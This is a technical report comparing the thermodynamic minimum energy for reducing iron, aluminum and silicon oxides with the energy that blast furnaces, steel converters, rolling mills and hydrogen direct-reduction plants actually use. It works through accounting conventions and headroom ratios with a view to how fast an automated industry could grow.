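# Minimum energies for making iron, aluminum and silicon, current plant energy use, and what the gap means for the doubling time of automated industry

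## Minimum energy and how to compare it with what a plant uses

Iron, aluminum and silicon are among the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. Industry uses iron mainly as steel, aluminum for power lines and light structures, and silicon for solar cells and computer chips. In nature, all three are almost always bound to oxygen, most simply in oxides such as red iron ore and quartz. Separating them from the oxygen takes energy.

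The energy needed to refine a kilogram of metal matters to any plant that pays for fuel and power. In an industry whose machines build more machines, using less energy per kilogram would also let the stock of machines double sooner, if energy is what limits growth. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for refining each oxide, which anyone can calculate with a chemistry textbook. Comparing that minimum with what a working plant uses is harder, because two careful analysts can report figures 40% apart for the same furnace.

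### Enthalpy, Gibbs energy and exergy

Chemists call removing oxygen "reduction" and the substance that takes it away the "reductant". In a blast furnace the reductant is carbon, which leaves as carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide. Hydrogen can also be the reductant, and it leaves as water. An electric current can also split an oxide. To find the least energy that any route could use, it is simplest to compare only the starting material, pure oxide at 25 °C, with the products, pure element and oxygen gas at 25 °C.

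The reaction enthalpy, ΔH, is the total energy that this change absorbs, heat and work together. The Gibbs free energy, ΔG, is the part that has to arrive as work, for instance as electricity. The relation between them is

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the change in entropy, a measure of how widely energy has dispersed. Splitting an oxide releases a gas from a solid, so entropy rises, and heat from the surroundings can cover part of the bill at no cost.

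For example, LibreTexts' *Standard Thermodynamic Properties for Selected Substances*, a table from an open online textbook, gives a ΔH of 824.2 kJ and a ΔG of 742.2 kJ for splitting one mole of iron oxide (Fe₂O₃). The difference is 82 kJ, which equals the temperature (298 K) times the ΔS of 275 J/K calculated from the table's entropies. Room-temperature surroundings can supply those 82 kJ as heat, but the other 742 kJ must be work. This minimum work, at room temperature and pressure, is the Gibbs floor.

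A hot furnace doesn't lower the minimum energy. Heating the oxide reduces the work needed to split it by roughly 27 kJ per mole for every 100 °C, but the heat needed rises by about the same amount, and producing heat at furnace temperature takes fuel or electricity.

Heat and electricity can be compared by their exergy, the part of an energy flow that could become work in the given surroundings. A megajoule of electricity is a megajoule of exergy. For heat at absolute temperature T, the fraction that is exergy is 1 − T₀/T, where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, so a megajoule of heat at 1,000 °C contains about 0.77 MJ of exergy and a megajoule at 100 °C only about 0.20 MJ. Parker, Woolsey and Menon (2025) argue that the usual cost figures for heat and electricity are not comparable for this reason. They find that per unit of exergy, moderate- and high-temperature heat costs about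 as much as electricity, 5 to 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while low-temperature heat costs more than 50 cents.

Materials also have exergy, which Adams (2025), writing on process design, describes as the minimum work needed to make a product from what the environment supplies. It differs slightly from the Gibbs floor. *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* (2020), a paper on silicon production, explains that Gibbs energies are measured from the pure elements, while exergy is measured from the stable form in which a substance occurs in nature. For these three oxides the choice hardly matters. The main correction applies if a plant releases its oxygen into air, which is only a fifth oxygen, rather than as pure gas. This lowers the minimum work by less than 1% in each case.

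### The three floors

Standard tables list the energy of forming a compound from its elements. Splitting the compound takes the same amount with the sign reversed, so the only remaining step is to divide by the mass of the element released. For iron:

Fe₂O₃ → 2 Fe + 1½ O₂, ΔG = +742.2 kJ

Two moles of iron weigh 2 × 55.85 = 111.7 grams, so the minimum energy for iron is 742.2 kJ ÷ 111.7 g = 6.6 kJ per gram, or 6.6 MJ/kg. The same calculation gives the minimum energies for aluminum and silicon.

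| Oxide | Gibbs energy (kJ/mol) | Element released (g/mol) | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg of element) | Gibbs floor (kWh/kg) | Reaction enthalpy (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fe₂O₃ (hematite) | 742.2 | 111.7 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Al₂O₃ (alumina) | 1,582 | 53.96 | 29.3 | 8.1 | 31.1 |
| SiO₂ (quartz) | 856.3 | 28.09 | 30.5 | 8.5 | 32.4 |

The minimum work needed to make a kilogram of aluminum or silicon is more than four times that for iron. One reason is that their oxides hold oxygen more tightly. Removing a mole of oxygen gas takes 495 kJ from iron oxide, 856 kJ from quartz and 1,055 kJ from alumina. The other reason is that iron atoms are heavier, so there is less oxygen to remove per kilogram of iron. The oxides contain 0.43 kg of oxygen per kilogram of iron, 0.89 kg per kilogram of aluminum and 1.14 kg per kilogram of silicon. Silicon has the highest minimum of the three because it has the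 most oxygen to remove, even though alumina is more tightly bonded than quartz.

The numbers are well established. *Thermodynamic properties of minerals and related substances at 298.15 K* (Robie and Hemingway, 1995), the US Geological Survey's reference compilation, gives 744.4 kJ for hematite, 1,582.3 kJ for alumina and 856.3 kJ for quartz, each with an uncertainty of little more than 1 kJ. The largest difference from the textbook table is 0.3%, for iron.

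The minimum energy depends more on the choice of ore than on the choice of table. Magnetite (Fe₃O₄), the other main iron ore, contains less oxygen per atom of iron, and its minimum is 6.1 MJ/kg.

### Carbon is a fuel as well as a reductant

When carbon takes oxygen from an oxide, it burns, and its chemical energy supplies part of what is needed to break down the oxide. A plant's electricity use does not include this energy.

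Aluminum smelters are the clearest case, because the process consumes their carbon electrodes. Forming carbon dioxide releases 394.4 kJ of Gibbs energy per mole, and each mole of alumina yields 1.5 moles of carbon dioxide. The electricity therefore has to supply only 1,582 − 592 = 990 kJ per mole of alumina, or 18.4 MJ per kilogram of aluminum instead of 29.3 (both at 25 °C). The other 11 MJ comes from a third of a kilogram of carbon, so quoting 18.4 MJ as the minimum energy for aluminum leaves out a fuel.

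For iron, the choice of how to count carbon changes the figure for the whole plant. Sohn and Olivas-Martinez (2014), in *Methods for Calculating Energy Requirements for Processes*, calculated the energy use of an average blast furnace both ways. The furnace and the preparation of its ore and coke take 17.96 GJ per tonne of iron (the same number as MJ/kg) if all the carbon is counted at its heat of combustion, but 12.69 GJ if only the carbon burned for heat is counted and the rest is treated as a chemical ingredient. The difference of 5.27 GJ is the heat of combustion of the carbon that removed the oxygen from the ore.

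Sohn and Olivas-Martinez recommend the lower figure as the industry standard. They point out that no ironmaking plant splits iron oxide into iron and oxygen gas, and that the difference in energy use between processes is about the same with either figure. The ratio of energy used to reaction enthalpy, however, depends on how carbon is counted. On their numbers, the ratio for the blast furnace route is 2.4 if all carbon is included in both quantities, 6.0 if the reductant is excluded from both, and 1.7 if the two conventions are mixed.

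Another calculation by Sohn and Olivas-Martinez gives a second reason to count the reductant. For an experimental process that reduces fine magnetite with hydrogen, they get 5.74 GJ per tonne with the reductant left out. This is below the Gibbs floor for magnetite because it omits the energy of the hydrogen. Reducing hematite with hydrogen at room temperature takes only about 0.3 MJ of work per kilogram of iron, but splitting water to get that hydrogen takes at least 6.4 MJ, and the sum is the Gibbs floor for hematite. Coal, unlike hydrogen, does not have to be manufactured, but a tonne used in a blast furnace is still unavailable for other uses.

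### Electricity at the plant and fuel at the power station

Delivered energy is the electricity and fuel that arrive at the plant. Primary energy is energy at its source, so electricity is counted as the fuel that a power station burned to make it.

AIST's *Forging the Future of Iron Energy*, a presentation from the steel industry's technology association, lists the energy for melting scrap in an electric furnace as 2.1 GJ per tonne of steel at the site and 5.2 GJ per tonne in primary energy. The primary figure is about 2.5 times the site figure, a ratio that doesn't depend on the furnace.

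Including power-station losses can greatly change a comparison with the Gibbs floor. *The Potential Role of a Hydrogen Network in Europe* (2022), an energy-system modeling study, gives 15.4 MWh per tonne for the whole route from bauxite (aluminum ore) to aluminum if every step ran on electricity. That is 55 MJ/kg, or 1.9 times the floor. Multiplying by 2.5 to account for power-station losses raises it to 139 MJ/kg, or 4.7 times the floor, and a reader could easily conclude that smelters waste most of their energy.

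Silicon shows the same thing in exergy terms. *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* reports an exergy efficiency of 18% for silicon made with coal power and 52.5% with hydropower, neither with any recovery of waste heat. (The comparison flatters hydropower somewhat, because that case assumes that no silicon is lost in the furnace.)

Primary energy is the sensible measure for estimating how much coal a country will burn. But an industry that runs on solar panels burns no fuel to make its electricity, so the multiplier that converts electricity to primary energy has no meaning. The relevant measure is how much electricity the panels must deliver.

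### Where the count begins

The Gibbs minimum energies assume a starting material of pure oxide, which mines do not produce. Digging, crushing, washing and chemically cleaning the ore to get it can take far more energy than thermodynamics requires.

Before aluminum can be smelted, refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, recover aluminum hydroxide from the solution and bake it into alumina. From the values in Robie and Hemingway, turning the hydroxide mineral gibbsite into alumina and liquid water needs a minimum of about 0.3 MJ of work per kilogram of aluminum. *The Potential Role of a Hydrogen Network in Europe* gives 2.3 MWh of heat per tonne for the alumina step. If that means a tonne of aluminum, as the neighboring figures suggest, the step uses 8.3 MJ per kilogram of aluminum. If it means a tonne of alumina, the step uses 15.6 MJ per kilogram of aluminum, since each kilogram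 of the metal takes 1.89 kg of alumina. Either way, the step uses more than twenty times its chemical minimum, and energy figures that start at the smelter leave it out.

Before the furnace stage, ironmakers bake coal into coke and bind fine ore into lumps or pellets that gas can flow between. Sohn and Olivas-Martinez put these steps at 5.68 GJ per tonne of iron, nearly a third of their 17.96 GJ total. *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues, 2000), a study for the US Department of Energy, leaves these steps out and reports that blast furnaces use 13 to 14 GJ per tonne of molten iron. The two results are roughly consistent, since subtracting 5.68 from 17.96 leaves 12.28 GJ per tonne.

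The preparation steps also have substantial theoretical minimums. *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry* calculates 2.59 GJ for coking, 1.36 GJ for sintering (fusing fine ore into lumps) and 1.02 GJ for pelletizing, compared with 8.81 GJ for ironmaking itself. Under the most favorable conditions in the analysis, sintering falls to 0.98 GJ and ironmaking to 8.38 GJ, so even a theoretical minimum depends on assumptions about the materials. A plant that could feed loose ore straight into its reactor would not need sintering at all.

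### Theoretical and practical minimums

Published benchmarks follow different methods, so technologies can't be compared directly, according to *A robust framework for estimating theoretical minimum energy requirements for industrial processes* (2025), from the University of Birmingham. The paper proposes a single procedure, based on thermodynamics, for calculating the theoretical and practical minimum energy of any industrial process and comparing both with current practice and best practice. Its detailed cases are ironmaking and the production of ethylene, the raw material of the most common plastic. It also examines how the feedstock and the process temperature change the result. Both matter for metals because the feedstock determines the chemistry and the temperature determines how much heat the products carry out of the furnace.

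*Assessing minimum energy requirements and emissions for different raw material compositions* (Favero Bolson, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025) models the theoretical and practical minimum energy for making clinker, the kiln product that cement makers grind into cement, from 3,738 mixtures of raw material. The theoretical minimum is the enthalpy of the reactions, 1.60 to 1.76 MJ/kg. The practical minimum also includes the energy to heat the raw material and is 2.95 to 3.11 MJ/kg. The paper estimates that improvements could lower the practical minimum to between 1.85 and 2.5 MJ/kg.

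The practical minimum can change a lot, because it depends on how much of the heat in its products a plant's equipment can recover. No law of physics requires the plant to waste that heat. The theoretical minimum changes only if the raw material or the product changes.

Fruehan and colleagues took a similar approach to iron 25 years earlier, adding one real-world condition at a time:

- Pure Fe₂O₃ to molten iron at its melting point takes 8.6 GJ per tonne. Heating and melting account for 1.3 of this, and the remaining 7.3 is the reaction enthalpy, in good agreement with the table above.
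- Blast furnaces make iron with about 5% carbon dissolved in it, and that carbon has fuel value. This raises the minimum to 9.8.
- Real ore contains other rock and real coke contains ash, and the furnace has to heat and melt both. The practical minimum is 10.4.

Actual furnaces use 13 to 14 GJ, which is 25 to 35% more than the 10.4 GJ minimum and about double the Gibbs floor of 6.6 GJ. The 10.4 GJ figure is more useful to a furnace manager because it describes the best that a blast furnace could do. The 6.6 GJ figure is needed to assess what any future process could achieve, since another process might not melt the iron or put carbon in it.

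Sources use the word "practical" differently. Favero Bolson and colleagues use it for the energy needed for the reactions plus the heating of the raw material, while Fruehan and colleagues use it for a minimum that includes an allowance for impurities. From here on, "practical minimum" means the energy use that engineers think is reachable with technology now under development.

### The convention from here on

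Unless labeled otherwise, figures are delivered energy per kilogram of product. They include all fuel and reductant, including carbon electrodes and the energy content of hydrogen, and the text states which production steps each figure covers. A weakness of this measure is that it treats a megajoule of heat and a megajoule of electricity as equally valuable, so the report lists electricity separately where the mix matters.

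Headroom is the energy a process uses now divided by its minimum energy, with both figures covering the same steps and inputs. For the average blast furnace in Sohn and Olivas-Martinez, the headroom is 12.28 ÷ 6.6, or about 1.9, counting all the carbon but not the preparation of ore and coke.

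## Iron and steel by the blast furnace

The blast furnace is one of five main steps between iron ore and finished steel. Steelworks first turn fine ore into lumps and coal into coke. The furnace then makes liquid iron, an oxygen converter turns the iron into steel, and rolling mills shape it. Oxygen converters made 69.4% of the world's steel in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Global recycled steel consumption rises despite lower crude steel output in 2025*, and nearly all of their iron came from blast furnaces. Most other steel comes from electric arc furnaces, which mainly melt scrap.

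### Preparing the ore and the coal

In a blast furnace, hot gas rises through a descending column of ore and coke. Fine ore would block the gas, so steelworks first form it into larger pieces by sintering or pelletizing. In sintering, they mix the ore with limestone and coke dust and ignite the mixture so that the grains fuse. In pelletizing, they roll moist ore powder into balls and bake them.

Most of the energy in sintering and pelletizing goes into heating the ore. Fruehan and colleagues put the minimum at 1.2 GJ per tonne of sinter or pellets, which is the heat needed to bring the ore to 1,350 °C. They report that plants used 1.5 to 1.7 GJ. Because a tonne of steel takes more than a tonne of ore, plants used 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne of steel.

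Coke ovens heat coal to about 1,100 °C without air. Gas and tar escape, and each tonne of coal leaves about 0.77 tonnes of coke, a hard, porous carbon. According to worldsteel, the steel industry's international association, coke serves as fuel and reductant and also supports the column of ore in the furnace. The minimum energy for coking is 2.0 GJ per tonne of coke. Plants used 5.4 to 6.2 GJ, or 2.2 to 2.6 GJ per tonne of steel, after subtracting the energy in the gas and other by-products.

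Thermodynamics requires neither step, and most of the heat they use is lost when the sinter and coke cool.

### Inside the furnace

Blowers force air preheated to 1,000 °C or more through nozzles near the bottom of the furnace. There the coke burns to carbon monoxide:

2 C + O₂ → 2 CO

Operators also inject powdered coal at this point to replace some of the coke, which costs more, as *Predictive control of blast furnace temperature in steelmaking* (2025) describes. The carbon monoxide rises and takes oxygen from the ore in stages, with this overall result:

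Fe₂O₃ + 3 CO → 2 Fe + 3 CO₂

This reaction releases about 25 kJ per mole of ore, so it needs no heat from outside. Ironmaking uses energy in the form of the carbon that becomes carbon monoxide. In the hotter, lower part of the furnace, some of the carbon dioxide reacts with coke and turns back into carbon monoxide. This absorbs 172 kJ per mole of carbon dioxide, so the furnace must burn more carbon to supply that heat.

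The iron melts, trickles down over the coke and dissolves carbon until it contains about 5%. It collects at the bottom at around 1,450 °C, under a layer of slag, which is a molten mixture of lime, rock from the ore and ash from the coke. Steelmakers call the liquid iron "hot metal".

### From the Gibbs floor to a working furnace

The table breaks down the gap between the Gibbs floor and the 13 to 14 GJ that plants used. All the figures above the floor come from detailed calculations by Fruehan and colleagues.

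| What the figure covers | GJ per tonne | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs floor | 6.6 | |
| Reaction enthalpy | 7.35 | 0.7 |
| Heating and melting the iron | 8.62 | 1.3 |
| Dissolving 5% carbon in it | 9.81 | 1.2 |
| Melting the rock in the ore, with lime | 10.22 | 0.4 |
| Reducing some silicon and manganese | 10.27 | 0.05 |
| Melting the ash from the coke | 10.42 | 0.15 |
| Plants around 2000 | 13–14 | 2.6–3.6 |

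The figures up to 8.62 are per tonne of pure iron, and the later ones are per tonne of hot metal.

The first increase is heat that a furnace gets from fuel, not from its surroundings. The second is heat that leaves with the liquid iron, which a plant could recover only by capturing it as the metal cools.

The 50 kg of carbon dissolved in a tonne of hot metal, which the converter later burns, has a heat of combustion of about 1.64 GJ. But the tonne contains only 950 kg of iron, which saves 0.37 GJ of reaction enthalpy, and it leaves the furnace cooler than pure iron would, which saves about 0.09 GJ. The net increase is 1.2 GJ.

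Impure ore and coke add only 0.6 GJ in total, about 6%. Each extra percentage point of silica in the ore adds about 0.11 GJ.

The last increase is the difference between this calculation and actual plants. The calculation leaves out heat lost through the furnace walls, losses in machinery and spilled metal. Plants typically lose 1 to 3% of their hot metal in handling and treatment, and each percentage point adds 0.1 GJ to energy use unless the plant recovers the iron. The 13 to 14 GJ figure is an average across modern and less efficient plants in the United States, Japan and Europe.

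### The gas that leaves the top

All of these hot metal figures subtract the energy in the gas that leaves the furnace. Fruehan and colleagues put this credit at 5.4 to 5.6 GJ per tonne of hot metal, almost as large as the Gibbs floor.

The gas contains so much energy because removing oxygen from iron oxide can't use up all the carbon monoxide. At 900 °C, the last stage of reduction, from FeO to iron, stops when about a third of the carbon monoxide has become carbon dioxide. Higher in the furnace, the less reduced oxides can use some of what remains, but a large share still leaves unburned. Chemical equilibrium sets this limit, so better insulation would not change it.

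*The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a study of Germany's energy system, says a blast furnace uses 5.06 kWh of coal and coke, 0.07 kWh of natural gas and 0.06 kWh of electricity per kilogram of pig iron, or 18.7 GJ per tonne in total. Subtracting 5.5 GJ for the gas that leaves the furnace gives 13.2 GJ, within the range that Fruehan and colleagues report.

The same furnace uses 13.2 GJ per tonne if the plant uses all of the furnace's gas, and 18.7 GJ if it burns the gas off as waste. Most plants use the gas to preheat the furnace's air, reheat steel and generate electricity. worldsteel reports that gases from the coke ovens, blast furnace and converter typically cover more than 60% of a steelworks' energy needs.

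A full credit is still generous, because it treats a megajoule of this weak gas as equal to a megajoule of coke. A power station with an efficiency of 36% would turn 5.5 GJ of the gas into only 2 GJ of electricity.

### The converter and the melting of scrap

Hot metal contains so much carbon that it would crack if rolled. In the oxygen converter, a large tilting vessel, pure oxygen burns out nearly all the carbon, mostly to carbon monoxide. This step needs no fuel. Burning the carbon in a tonne of hot metal releases about 0.46 GJ, enough to overheat the steel, so operators add cold scrap to absorb the heat. Fruehan and colleagues calculate that a tonne of hot metal can melt 290 kg of scrap and yield 1.24 tonnes of steel.

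The added scrap makes steel appear to need less energy than the iron it comes from. Dividing the 9.8 GJ minimum for hot metal by 1.24 gives 7.9 GJ per tonne of steel, and the 13 to 14 GJ that plants used becomes 10.5 to 11.5 GJ. But these figures leave out the energy that was once used to reduce the scrap from ore.

The carbon monoxide from the converter carries away another 0.95 to 1.0 GJ per tonne of steel. Burning a tenth of it inside the vessel could melt 80 kg more scrap per tonne of hot metal, if all of the heat reached the metal. The converter step releases energy, so its theoretical energy use is negative. *Theoretical Energy Consumption Analysis for Sustainable Practices in Iron and Steel Industry* calculates −0.16 GJ, or −0.58 GJ under the most favorable conditions. Real converters consume 0.2 to 0.4 GJ per tonne.

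Scrap can also go straight into an electric arc furnace. It has no oxygen to remove, so its Gibbs floor is zero, but melting it still takes heat. Heating and melting pure iron takes 1.27 GJ per tonne, and raising it to a working temperature of 1,600 °C brings the total to 1.33 GJ. With 1% dirt in the scrap and air leaking into the furnace, Fruehan and colleagues get 1.58 GJ. Plants used 2.1 to 2.4 GJ, or 1.6 to 1.8 times the 1.33 GJ minimum for pure iron. The German study gives a higher figure of 2.8 GJ, of which 2.1 GJ is electricity.

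Melting scrap takes about a sixth of the energy of making hot metal, and an even smaller fraction if sintering ore and coking coal are included. But a fast-growing economy has too little scrap to rely on it.

### Rolling

Rolling mills squeeze thick slabs into sheet. The work per unit volume is approximately

E = σ × ε × c

where σ is the yield stress (the pressure at which the steel starts to flow), ε is the natural logarithm of the ratio of starting to final thickness, and c is a correction factor of about 0.7.

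For a slab hot-rolled from 254 mm to 2 mm, ε is ln 127, or 4.84. Hot steel is soft, with a yield stress of roughly 58 MPa in this calculation, so the work is 197 MJ per cubic meter, or 0.025 GJ per tonne. Cold rolling from 2 mm to 1 mm takes less work, 0.017 GJ per tonne, because the change in thickness is much smaller, even though cold steel is nearly five times as strong.

Plants used 2.0 to 2.4 GJ per tonne for hot rolling, which is 80 to 96 times the minimum and the highest ratio of any step. Cold rolling used 1.0 to 1.4 GJ. Hot rolling's ratio is so high mainly because many plants let the slab cool after casting and then reheat it. Reheating a cold slab to 1,200 °C takes at least 0.83 GJ, about 33 times the work of rolling it. A slab that enters the mill at 900 °C needs 0.27 GJ of heat, and one that arrives at rolling temperature needs none.

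Eliminating the energy used in hot rolling would save a little over 2 GJ per tonne, while a blast furnace uses about 7 GJ more than the Gibbs floor. Reducing the steel lost after rolling may matter as much. The Cambridge Use Less Group's *Steel Efficiency Analysis* estimates that manufacturers cut off a quarter of all steel before it reaches a product, so each kilogram in a finished product takes 1.33 kg of cast steel. The offcuts return as scrap, so the energy used to reduce their ore isn't lost, but melting and rolling them again takes more energy.

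### What the world average includes

According to worldsteel, steelmaking took about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s and 20.95 GJ in 2024, a fall of 58%. The fall ended well before 2024, since worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators report 2025* (2025) gives 20.10 GJ for 2007, a low of 19.53 GJ in 2018 and 21.30 GJ in 2023. A change of method may explain part of the rise after 2018. Since 2021 the average has included steel made from direct reduced iron (DRI), which is iron reduced without melting. worldsteel did not recalculate earlier years, according to its *Sustainability Indicators 2024 report* (2024).

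The average for 2024 combines three very different routes:

| Route | Energy, 2024 (GJ/t) | Scrap in the charge | Electricity as a share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace and oxygen converter | 23.88 | about 10% | 10–15% |
| Scrap in an electric arc furnace | 9.84 | over 70% | 50–70% |
| DRI in an electric arc furnace | 23.30 | under 30% | 25–40% |

Oxygen converters make about 70% of the world's steel. If roughly a fifth comes from the scrap route, these figures average 20.95 GJ. Using more scrap would lower the average even if no plant became more efficient.

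The 9.84 GJ for scrap is far above the 2.1 to 2.4 GJ that Fruehan and colleagues report for melting it, mainly because the two figures measure different things. worldsteel's method became the basis of the standard ISO 14404. *Energy Reporting Guideline for Thailand Iron & Steel Industries*, from the United Nations technology network CTCN, lists the standard's conversion factor for electricity as 9.8 GJ per megawatt-hour, although a megawatt-hour is 3.6 GJ when it reaches the plant. On that basis, worldsteel's figures are largely primary energy. Counting electricity at 3.6 GJ per megawatt-hour instead lowers the scrap figure to between 5.5 and 6.7 GJ.

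Rolling accounts for much of the remaining difference. According to worldsteel's *Climate action data collection*, the data cover everything on the site, including hot rolling, cold rolling and zinc coating. Plants differ in how much of this they do, which adds 5 to 20% noise to comparisons. The data exclude mining and transport. worldsteel puts mining, preparing and transporting raw materials at about 10% of the total energy for blast furnace steel and 5% for the electric arc route.

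Dividing 20.95 GJ by the Gibbs floor of 6.6 GJ gives 3.2, which is close to the correct headroom for steel made from ore, but only because errors in the 20.95 GJ figure largely cancel. Power-station losses and rolling make it too high for this comparison, and scrap makes it too low.

### Headroom for steel made from ore

A fair comparison starts with unprepared ore and coal, ends with liquid steel and leaves out scrap. The plants in Fruehan and colleagues used about 0.81 tonnes of hot metal per tonne of steel and got the rest of the metal from scrap. Steel made from ore alone would need about 1.05 tonnes, because hot metal is 95% iron. Scaling up the blast furnace, sintering and coking to match gives this breakdown, using the middle of each range:

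| Where the energy goes | GJ per tonne of steel |
|---|---|
| Gibbs floor | 6.6 |
| Other heat for the reaction and for melting the iron | 1.9 |
| Carbon dissolved in the iron | 1.7 |
| Slag and furnace losses | 3.9 |
| Sintering or pelletizing | 2.9 |
| Coking | 3.1 |
| Converter | 0.3 |
| Total (before rounding) | 20.5 |

The headroom is 20.5 ÷ 6.6, or 3.1, with a range of 2.9 to 3.3 based on the ranges for the individual steps. Including hot rolling would raise the middle value to 3.4. For a plant that collects its converter gas, subtracting a little over 1 GJ from the 20.5 lowers the headroom to 2.9.

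worldsteel's current data lead to a similar result. Counting electricity as delivered lowers the 23.88 GJ for the blast furnace route to about 22 GJ, and removing rolling leaves 18 to 20 GJ. About 10% of the metal is scrap, so the floor is 5.9 GJ instead of 6.6, and the headroom is between 3.0 and 3.4. The 17.96 GJ that Sohn and Olivas-Martinez calculated for an average blast furnace with its ore and coke preparation gives 2.7, without the converter. A headroom of about 3, with a range of 2.7 to 3.4, fits all of these figures.

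Estimates of the gap between average and best plants vary widely. A slide from the International Energy Agency (IEA 2019) gives about 20 GJ per tonne of crude steel for the average blast furnace and 12 GJ for state-of-the-art furnaces, which suggests a possible saving of 40%. The Use Less Group estimates that the world average is only a little more than 10% away from best practice.

The slide probably mixes figures for the blast furnace alone with a figure for the whole production chain. Its minimums of 9.8 and 10.4 GJ match those of Fruehan and colleagues, which are per tonne of hot metal and exclude sintering and coking. The 12 GJ figure also fits the furnace alone, but 20 GJ is far too high for that and close to the total for the whole chain. If 12 GJ is right for the best furnaces, ore-based steel made with one of them still has a headroom of about 2.9 when ore and coke preparation are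 average.

Jamison, Kramer and colleagues estimate in *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* that the best available technology would have cut the energy use of six major American steelmaking processes by 24% in 2010. Technology under development would bring the cut to 39%, reducing energy use to their practical minimum. These figures exclude fossil energy used as a raw material, and they probably exaggerate the savings because plants ran below capacity in 2010. Hot and cold rolling account for 55% of what existing technology could save across the industry, partly because more than half of American steel already came from scrap, which needs rolling but no blast furnace. Ironmaking offers the largest savings from new technology, at 32%.

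For steel from ore, sintering and coking account for 6 of the 13.9 GJ per tonne above the Gibbs floor, more than the slag and furnace losses combined. A process that used loose ore and ordinary coal could avoid both steps. HIsarna, an experimental furnace of this kind, may save around 20% of today's energy use, according to the Use Less Group. That would cut the total of 20.5 GJ per tonne by about 4 GJ, to roughly 2.5 times the Gibbs floor.

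## Ironmaking with hydrogen and with electricity

Hydrogen or an electric current can replace the carbon in a blast furnace. Steelmakers are interested in these routes mainly because they release little carbon dioxide. They don't necessarily use less energy, since a plant may replace the energy from coal with a similar amount from electricity.

### Direct reduction and the hydrogen it needs

In direct reduction, hot gas removes the oxygen from iron ore without melting it. Ore pellets sink through a shaft while the gas rises between them. They come out as porous sponge iron, which an electric furnace then melts.

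Most shaft furnaces run on natural gas, which the plant first converts to a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide. In *The (New) Gold Standard for Ironmaking*, a presentation by the plant designer Midrex, Chevrier reports that the company's commercial plants use 2.4 to 2.6 Gcal of gas and about 100 kWh of electricity per tonne of briquetted iron, or 10.4 to 11.2 GJ in total. A tonne of briquettes contains about 0.95 tonnes of iron, so the middle of this range is 11.3 GJ per tonne of iron. This is less than the 13 to 14 GJ for blast furnace iron, and the plant needs no coke.

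With pure hydrogen, the overall reaction is

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Three moles of hydrogen weigh 6.05 grams and free 111.7 grams of iron, so a tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen. Electrolyzers, which split water with electricity, typically use 50 to 55 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. Making the hydrogen for a tonne of iron therefore takes 9.7 to 10.7 GJ of electricity, while the minimum work to make it from water is 6.4 GJ. The electrolyzer losses of 3 to 4 GJ are the largest single excess over the minimum in the hydrogen route.

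Splitting steam instead of liquid water could reduce the energy needed to make hydrogen. Liquid water takes 286 kJ per mole to split and steam takes 242, and waste heat can supply the difference by evaporating the water. *Solid Oxide Electrolysis Cells* (2025), a review of high-temperature electrolyzers, discusses steelmaking as one use for them. Steelworks suit these electrolyzers because they have plenty of waste heat.

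### Why the furnace circulates so much gas

A shaft furnace that received only 54 kg of hydrogen per tonne of iron would not work, for both chemical and thermal reasons.

The ore loses its oxygen in steps, from Fe₂O₃ to Fe₃O₄ to FeO and finally to iron. As in a blast furnace, the last step limits how much of the gas can react. Chevrier's equilibrium charts show that this step stops unless the gas contains at least two molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of water vapor, so at most a third of the hydrogen can react there. The step removes two of the three oxygen atoms in Fe₂O₃, which takes two molecules of hydrogen, so at least six must pass through, twice the number in the equation.

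The need for heat raises the requirement further. At 800 °C, reducing FeO with carbon monoxide releases about 18 kJ per mole, while reducing it with hydrogen absorbs about 16 kJ. The reaction with hydrogen therefore cools the pellets, which slows reduction.

Per tonne of iron, the whole reaction absorbs 0.9 GJ if the water leaves as vapor, and iron that leaves at 800 °C carries away another 0.5 GJ. But 54 kg of hydrogen heated to 800 °C brings in only 0.6 GJ. To supply this heat, the furnace would need 2.3 times as much gas if the gas left at room temperature, and it needs more in practice because the gas leaves warmer than that.

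Ranzani da Costa, Wagner and Patisson (2014), in *Modelling a new, low CO2 emissions, hydrogen steelmaking process*, simulated a furnace that makes a million tonnes of iron a year with hydrogen at 800 °C. They used 3.8 times as much hydrogen as the reaction equation requires, chiefly to bring in enough heat. By the heat balance above, this flow carries 2.3 GJ per tonne into the furnace and 0.9 GJ out, leaving at around 325 °C. Natural gas plants use a smaller excess, since the inlet and outlet gas compositions that Chevrier lists imply a flow of roughly 2.6 times the theoretical need.

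Hotter gas would carry more heat but create other problems. In experiments on small cubes of ore, Ranzani da Costa and colleagues found that reduction was fastest at 800 °C. At higher temperatures the new iron became denser and its pores closed, trapping oxide inside. Hot pellets also stick together, so Chevrier puts the practical limit for a commercial shaft at about 1,050 °C, depending on the pellets and their coating. *Optimal sizing of a hydrogen-based direct reduced iron-electric arc furnace system* (2026), which models a complete steelworks, assumes reduction at 1,050 °C, which leaves no margin.

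The simulated furnace finished reducing the ore within 4 meters, while a conventional one needs 9 meters to reach 92% reduction. Faster reduction would make the furnace smaller and cheaper, but it doesn't change the heat balance.

### Reheating the gas and melting the iron

The plant recycles the extra hydrogen. It cools the gas leaving the furnace until the water condenses, adds fresh hydrogen and sends the mixture back through a heater. This takes energy to reheat the gas and to run the compressors that move it.

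Heating the gas takes 2.3 GJ per tonne of iron with no heat recovery, or 1.4 GJ if all the heat in the outgoing gas is recovered. *Optimal sizing of a hydrogen-based direct reduced iron-electric arc furnace system* includes heat recovery from both the gas and the hot iron, and an electric heater supplies the rest. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* assumes 5.5 GJ of heat per tonne, plus 0.5 GJ of electricity. A well-designed plant seems unlikely to need that much heat, but the figure is a useful upper limit.

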